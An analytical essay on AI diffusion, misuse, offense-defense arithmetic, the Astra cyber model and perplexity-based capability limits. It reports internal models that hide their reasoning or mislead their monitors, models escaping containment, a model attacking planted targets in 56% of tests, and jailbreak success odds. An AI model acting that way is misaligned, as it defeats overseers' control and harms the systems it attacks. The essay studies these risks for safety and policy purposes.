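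### How far behind the accessible models are

Epoch AI publishes several estimates of the delay between the best closed models and those that anyone can download.

| Comparison | Lag | Period or date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index, allowing for measurement error | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| General index, requiring a strictly higher score | 6 months | January to May 2026 |
| Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
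| Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| General tests, for models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

To measure the lag on the general index, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the delays. An open model with a lower score still counts as having caught up if chance could explain the difference. Without that allowance, the lag grows from four months to six.

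The result is similar when measured by the size of the gap. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. An earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have probably lost a little ground overall.

On cyber tasks alone, however, AISI found that the lag had shortened to 4 to 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, still judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly.

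These figures may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI mentions the same pattern and thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

For home computers, Epoch AI used Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500. The limit is the card's memory, which has to hold the model's parameters, a working record of the conversation, and some overhead:

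memory needed = parameters + conversation record + overhead

The card has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the conversation and 2 for overhead, which leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters at about half a byte each. The lag ranged from 6.3 months on a general index to 12.4 months in a comparison where people vote for the better of two answers.

The estimate assumes fairly short conversations. Reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) in one answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the conversation record would then need 15 gibibytes. That leaves room on a gaming card for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for the 31-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that matched o1. Owners can compress the record to save space, but a model that "runs on a gaming card" may still be slower or less useful than the test scores suggest.

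Epoch AI argues that a short lag also makes it hard for a company to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability, so the company has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

### How far use has spread

Three surveys from 2026 measure different things, and none of them tells which model people use.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. About a quarter had, according to figures Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%. The bureau used to ask more narrowly about AI in producing goods or services, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with older ones.

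*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) reports that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The 53% can make AI seem more widespread than it is in practice, because it includes people who use a chatbot only a few times a year and have hardly changed how they work.

McKinsey, a consulting firm, asks companies around the world whether AI has affected their operating profit. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% reported an effect, and that share had not risen.

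The Census figure is lower than Gallup's partly because it counts businesses instead of people. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of businesses use it, but 91% of employees work for a business that does. McKinsey's figure can stay flat even if employees use AI more, as long as the time they save doesn't affect the company's accounts.

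There is little public data on how fast people move to new models, but Altman's figures for ChatGPT suggest that most people use whatever the provider sets as the default. The share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model more than tripled in days because OpenAI changed the product, even though those subscribers could have switched themselves for months before that.

Some users resist such changes. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, subscribers complained and the company brought it back within days. By January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT for good, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or several hundred thousand people out of several hundred million.

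An old model can stay in use much longer outside a chatbot app. A business that has built and tested software around one model has reasons to keep it. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that providers can't change or withdraw them, but this also lets people keep using a model with weak safeguards for as long as they want. Models in use are therefore probably newer on average in consumer apps than in business software, although nobody seems to publish figures that would settle this.

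### Whether diffusion sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects society only as people take it up. They separate four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread. Each step can go only so fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting small effects.

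On this view, a model's test scores on release day are a poor predictor of its effects over the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, even caution readers who became more sympathetic to their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them. The thesis is mainly about the slow steps after a capability exists, so a single release, weak or strong, is little evidence for or against it.

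The historian David Edgerton makes the related argument in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology usually follow inventions, which leads readers to overlook what most people were using. The German army of the Second World War, for example, relied heavily on horses for transport, though it is famous for its tanks. A historian of AI who wrote only about each year's strongest model would make the same mistake.

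In November 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, though they also expected capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Halving the length of trials would save as much time without better AI. The three therefore want researchers to study how to remove such bottlenecks, whereas sceptics often stop after identifying them.

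Past technologies may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because software updates can reach people who already have the product. Electricity required new wiring and often new factories, whereas OpenAI changed the default model for hundreds of millions of people in a day. But hospital procedures and rules about who is liable for a mistake don't change with the default model, and changing them may take as long as it always has. This is consistent with the surveys, in which many employees have tried AI but few use it daily.

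Another objection concerns which tasks a forecaster counts. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu starts from the 20% of tasks, by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that automation would pay off for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would cut their costs by about 15%. That cut amounts to a productivity gain of 17.6%, which multiplied by 4.6% gives about 0.8%.

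Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", but thinks it is a mistake to base a ten-year forecast on today's list of tasks, because most of AI's future economic value will probably come from tasks it can't yet do. A 2016 article listing what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and image generation. This is a strong objection to counting only the systems in use now, but it doesn't show that new abilities will spread quickly once they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the delay even if Erdil is right about capability.

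### Effects that need almost no users

A technology can have some effects before it is widely used. Atomic bombs changed world politics after one country had used two of them. For AI, the clearest case is a model that its developer uses to build better models, which requires no customers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, an effect of this kind inside a single company.

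Unreleased models may now be well ahead of public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, states that both companies have models far more powerful than those on sale. According to the sources, these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources are anonymous and the report gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is.

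People outside a developer can still see some results of its unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models can also do damage outside the company that developed them, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Mills reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people see this as a solution, since companies could still use those models to build and sell products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then get a capability later than the company reaches it, or perhaps never, and tests of public models would become less and less informative about the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues instead expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and base much of their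 research agenda on that expectation.

A developer that keeps a model internal is also still exposed to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but they doubt current systems can do the open-ended part. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. Those tests can't show what unreleased models can do. AI has improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers, and the disagreement is partly about how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

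The speed of diffusion therefore limits effects that depend on many people changing what they do, but not what one organisation can do with a model it already has.

### Accidents and jobs

For reducing accidents over the next year, the most widely used systems usually matter more than the latest release. Suppose an older model handles 90% of some kind of work and makes 4 serious errors per 10,000 tasks, while the newest model handles 10% and makes 1. The average is 3.7. Halving the newest model's error rate lowers the average only to 3.65, but moving half of the older model's work to the newest model lowers it to 2.35.

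Judging which AI systems matter requires weighting the number of users by how much damage an error can cause, because a system with few users may control something important. A system that only one power company uses could black out a city, while a chatbot that makes minor mistakes for millions of people could do less harm in total.

Jobs also depend mainly on the systems employers use, but a job can disappear in a company that never adopts AI. Suppose 50 insurers each employ staff to process claims, and all of them hand that work to one supplier that does it with AI. A survey of businesses would find only one AI user, although AI had taken over the work of 50 departments. The share of work that AI does is a better measure here than the share of businesses that use it. Employers may also stop hiring because they expect better systems soon, so a model can affect jobs before anyone uses it.

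### Misuse

An attacker needs only one suitable model, so the average model in use matters less than the most capable one the attacker can get to help. Safeguards affect which model that is. Suppose an unreleased model would be worth 90 points to an attacker, a commercial model would be worth 80 without its safeguards but only 40 with them, and an open-weight model is worth 65. The attacker's best option is the open-weight model. If someone finds a reliable way around the commercial model's safeguards, that model becomes the best option, at 80 points, even though no company has released anything new.

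Government reviews don't always cover the model that would help an attacker most. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviewed some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open-source models as of August 2026. In the example, such a review would examine the model worth 40 points to an attacker and skip the one worth 65.

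Some harmful tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a more capable model adds little. For example, someone who makes fake sexual images of a classmate can use an old image generator on a home computer. For crimes like this, cost and ease of use matter more than the last few months of progress, so researchers should look at the tools offenders use.

Theft can also give outsiders access to a model its developer never meant to share. Pilz and colleagues list spying by rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups as one way capabilities spread. An assessment of which models a well-funded attacker could use should therefore include unreleased models behind weak security, even though ordinary criminals can't reach them.

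### Loss of control

For loss of control, the most capable system in existence usually matters most, whether or not it has been released. A model has to be very capable to evade its developers, and it can try to do so before release. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Counting only finished, public models would leave out these internal models and any still in training.

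A weaker model can be more likely to escape than a stronger one if it has more opportunities. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of its strongest model in a well-isolated system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in a month. It also runs a million copies of a weaker model with broad internet access, and each has a one-in-100-million chance. The expected number of escapes per month is 0.0001 for the strongest model and 0.01 for the weaker one, a hundred times as many.

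An escaped copy of the weaker model would probably do less damage and be easier to catch, so the strongest model could still account for most of the risk of a catastrophe. In this example, it does if its escape is more than 100 times as likely to lead to a catastrophe as the weaker model's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that ratio, so there is good reason to monitor widely deployed agents as well as the strongest model, particularly agents with broad permissions and little supervision.

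## Capability measured against the defences of the day

Comparing a model with the tools of 2021 shows how far attackers' tools have improved, and comparing it with rival models shows what one release adds. Neither comparison accounts for the defences an attacker has to get past. A program that breaks into banks through a software flaw is dangerous when someone writes it but nearly worthless once every bank has fixed the flaw.

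### A simple model of attack and defence

Let A be the attackers' capability and D the defenders', on the same scale. One simple way to combine them is

chance that an attack succeeds = A / (A + D)

With A at 1 and D at 9, one attack in ten succeeds. Economists call formulas like this contest success functions. This one depends only on the ratio of A to D, so the danger can stay level while both sides improve greatly. In the table, attack capability doubles every year.

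| Year | Attack | Defence that also doubles | Chance of success | Defence that grows by half | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 13.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 20.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 30.4 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 144 | 10% | 45.6 | 26% |

Someone measuring only attack capability would report the same results in both cases, a 16-fold rise over the fixed baseline and a doubling each year over the previous year's tools. But the danger per attack stays at 10% in one case and reaches 26% in the other.

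When defenders start matters as well as how fast they improve. If they start a year late and then double their capability every year, as attackers do, an attack's chance of success rises to 18% and stays there until defenders make up the lost year.

Harm can grow even if the success rate stays constant, because better tools also make attacks cheaper. If attacks rise from 1,000 to 16,000 a year, a 10% success rate means 1,600 successes instead of 100.

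Keeping up can cost one side more than the other. Cunningham (2025) quotes a definition of the "offense-defense balance" from military studies: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker can break through it with $1 million, the ratio is one third, and the company will find it expensive to keep up.

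The model's main weakness is that nobody can measure A and D on one scale. It also treats the balance as a property of the technology, but *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that technologies have no necessary balance and that their effect depends largely on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for example, can be destabilising, presumably because a country that feels safe from attack may be more willing to strike first.

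### What theorists hold fixed

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a fixed baseline to decide which systems deserve attention. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. A system could meet this definition in 2040 and still have little power if everyone around it had a similar system.

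Carlsmith deals with that possibility later in the argument. One premise is that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes do more than $1 trillion of damage. The next is that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance if the earlier premises hold, an estimate that human resistance and competing AI systems affect. The fixed definition therefore separates whether a system is powerful enough to worry about from whether anyone can stop it.

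Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures AI against two fixed baselines. The "human baseline" is the ability of a typical adult with the information sources and technical aids then available in rich countries. The "civilization baseline" is the combined ability of all humanity, also at the time of writing. Fixing the baselines lets Bostrom discuss how quickly AI might go from one to the other without the answer also depending on how quickly people get better tools. But to ask whether one project could dominate the world, Bostrom uses a different concept, a "decisive strategic advantage", which depends on the capabilities everyone else has at that moment.

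In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, and that people will already be using such systems widely. On this view, a new system should be compared with the world it arrives in rather than the world at a fixed date. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, which would give people time to see the change coming.

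In the simple model, Christiano's argument means that D rises along with A. This holds only if defenders use the slightly weaker systems, which hospitals and water companies may take years to do. The gap between the best system and the widely available ones must also stay small, which is less certain now that leading companies reportedly have much stronger models than the ones they sell.

Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. They keep the relation between the two sides' investments fixed to isolate the effect of the total. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. For instance, a defending army can cover a long border without gaps only if it is large enough.

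According to War on the Rocks, when both sides in cybersecurity find more software flaws, the attacker gains at first, mostly by finding flaws the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw, and the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

A little arithmetic shows the turning point. Suppose a program has N flaws, each side independently finds a share p of them, and the defender fixes a share f of those it finds. The number of flaws the attacker can use is

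usable flaws = N × p × (1 − f × p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws in 1,000 if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws in 1,000 if the defender fixes half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the danger rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, every improvement in tools for finding flaws helps the attacker. Whether AI ends up favouring defenders may therefore depend more on how quickly people fix flaws than on how well AI finds them.

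### Software flaws in 2026

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total number of flaws more than doubled, so they exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws and fewer than 700 of last year's. A steady share therefore doesn't mean that the danger is level. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves, and it doesn't show how much damage each one did. A similar problem affects historical claims that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. One argument for them is that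 death rates from war show no long-run trend, but *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance.

Fixing software flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, which means 4.3% of the total were marked fixed.

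If f stayed at 4.3% and both sides found 90% of flaws, attackers could use about 865 of every 1,000. The 4.3% figure will presumably rise, since some of the reports must be recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. An unfixed flaw is also harmless until an attacker finds it. But so far, finding thousands of flaws has done more to show defenders how much work they have than to protect them.

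### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model was partly a judgement about defences. A model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

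The word "hardened" makes the cyber threshold a moving baseline. If companies made their browsers and operating systems much harder to break into, a model that met the threshold in 2026 might not meet it in 2028. OpenAI's biological threshold, by contrast, refers to the tools of 2021, so better defences against disease can't change the result. A moving baseline seems right for measuring danger, provided the hardened systems in the test resemble the ones people run, since a secure new browser doesn't protect a hospital with ten-year-old software.

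OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it has placed at this level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. On that test, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led work, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating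 system.

These results describe Astra with the access OpenAI gives to approved security users. The standard version has more safeguards. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attackers can try again, however, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. OpenAI therefore also screens the model's use with separate classifiers and watches high-risk accounts across several conversations.

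OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative. It gave models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. It delayed parts of Astra's development and kept its large frontier training run on hold until August 28, when new security requirements were in place. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the first warning. It had judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to expand access for defenders later.

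Giving defenders the best tools first leaves attackers with fewer software flaws to exploit. Suppose defenders find and fix half of 1,000 flaws, and attackers with weaker tools find 10% of the remaining 500. Attackers can then exploit about 50 flaws, compared with 250 if both sides had the better tools. The advantage disappears if attackers get past the safeguards on those tools or a similar model becomes available to everyone.

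### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before that happens an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as the time society has to adapt to a new AI capability, from when someone first demonstrates it, usually at high cost, to when it has become cheap and widespread.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to the argument that society must stop the most capable AI models from spreading because they could help terrorists carry out massively harmful attacks. Toner considers it more realistic and less authoritarian to make good use of the time before these models spread. As training gets cheaper, preventing the spread would require ever closer control over who can buy and use computing power.

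A buffer is long enough only if defenders finish in time:

period of exposure = time defenders need − length of the buffer

AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that lag holds for Astra, anyone will be able to download a comparable model starting sometime between January and April 2027. An organisation that needs a year to replace its vulnerable systems would then be exposed for 5 to 8 months, while one that installs updates overnight would barely be exposed, provided the updates exist.

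Defences against biological threats are harder to update, because the human immune system can't be patched like software. New vaccines and better ventilation can take years, so a buffer of a few months might do little good.

The buffer also depends on what companies disclose. Defenders can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of, so the months a company keeps it secret don't help them unless the company uses that time to fix things itself. A temporary restriction can support adaptation by making the buffer longer, although Toner contrasts adaptation with nonproliferation. OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's security abilities do this. The main question is whether defenders can adapt quickly enough. Someone who thinks they can't, however much warning they get, has a reason to prefer permanent restrictions.

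### A limit relative to people

OpenAI has since proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and OpenAI would tie the first one to people's ability to monitor the models. OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

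The company suggests perplexity as a common measure. A language model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. Perplexity measures how badly the real text surprises the model:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time.

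*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for this measure a week earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and also published the company's own scores, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. On a collection of OpenAI's internal code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. Perplexity itself fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones.

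Under Pachocki's proposal, no developer would go below an agreed score until methods for understanding and monitoring models had reached a specific milestone, after which the next limit would apply. Defence would therefore have to improve before attack, which is the safer order even if the end point is the same. If attack (A) starts at 1 and defence (D) at 9, doubling attack first raises an attack's chance of success from 10% to 18% until defence doubles too. Doubling defence first lowers it to about 5% until attack doubles too and it returns to 10%.

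### Is the limit fixed or moving?

The measure stays fixed if everyone keeps using the same text and splitting it into tokens the same way. The limit would be a definite number at any given time, but it is meant to change when safeguards or people improve.

Perplexity is a poor measure for the part of the proposal that compares AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 beat people at this task. A limit that kept AI near human level on perplexity would have ruled out models that nobody considers superintelligent, so somebody has to decide by other means which score counts as "too far beyond people".

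Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models arrived in that time. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more dangerous through later training. Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable because their data and tokens differ. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and wants other companies to publish their scores.

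Cornelißen reports two further problems with using perplexity to measure ability. Google DeepMind researchers showed that a model with lower perplexity isn't always better. Also, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that minimum a tiny improvement might correspond to a large jump in ability.

A rule that limits AI to a multiple of human ability must also define whether that ability includes help from AI. Suppose people working alone have an ability of 100 and the rule allows AI to be twice as capable, so the limit is 200. If people using an AI at that limit reach 150, and the rule counts their assisted ability, the limit rises to 300. If they always reach three quarters of the AI's level, the next limits are 450 and 675, and the limit keeps rising. If they only ever reach half the AI's level, the limit stays at 200. Bostrom prevented the limit from raising itself in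 this way by tying the human baseline to the tools of one date.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The part about human ability does set no limit if ability includes what people can do with assistance, and if that rises quickly enough. The requirement for safeguards could still stop a developer, but only if someone else decides when the safeguards are adequate.

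### Defences that exist only on paper

Any measure that allows for defences gives companies a reason to count defences they don't have yet. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", so that safeguards can improve along with capability. This is a forecast, though it may well prove correct. In the simple model, if attack capability doubles and a company expects defence to double too, it would predict that the chance of a successful attack stays at 10%. If defence improves by only 20%, the chance rises to nearly 16%.

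Critics complain that developers promise defences more often than they deliver them, though nobody seems to have counted how many promises were kept. OpenAI's record this year is mixed. It held back its large training run until stronger controls were in place, and it now runs monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. But it has apparently not yet published the promised rewrite of its safety framework. Pachocki, whose proposal depends on better monitoring, doubts that progress in alignment and monitoring can keep up if AI research speeds up the way mathematics has.

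A cautious rule would count only defences already installed and tested by the day of the decision. If a promised defence arrives later, the company can repeat the assessment and relax its safeguards then. Counting a defence too early is more dangerous than counting it too late, especially for open-weight models.

The rule has a drawback, because some defences need the new model. Software makers can't fix the flaws that only Astra can find until someone uses Astra to find them. Releasing a model to defenders first lets them find these flaws, but the head start helps only if they fix them before attackers get an equally good tool.
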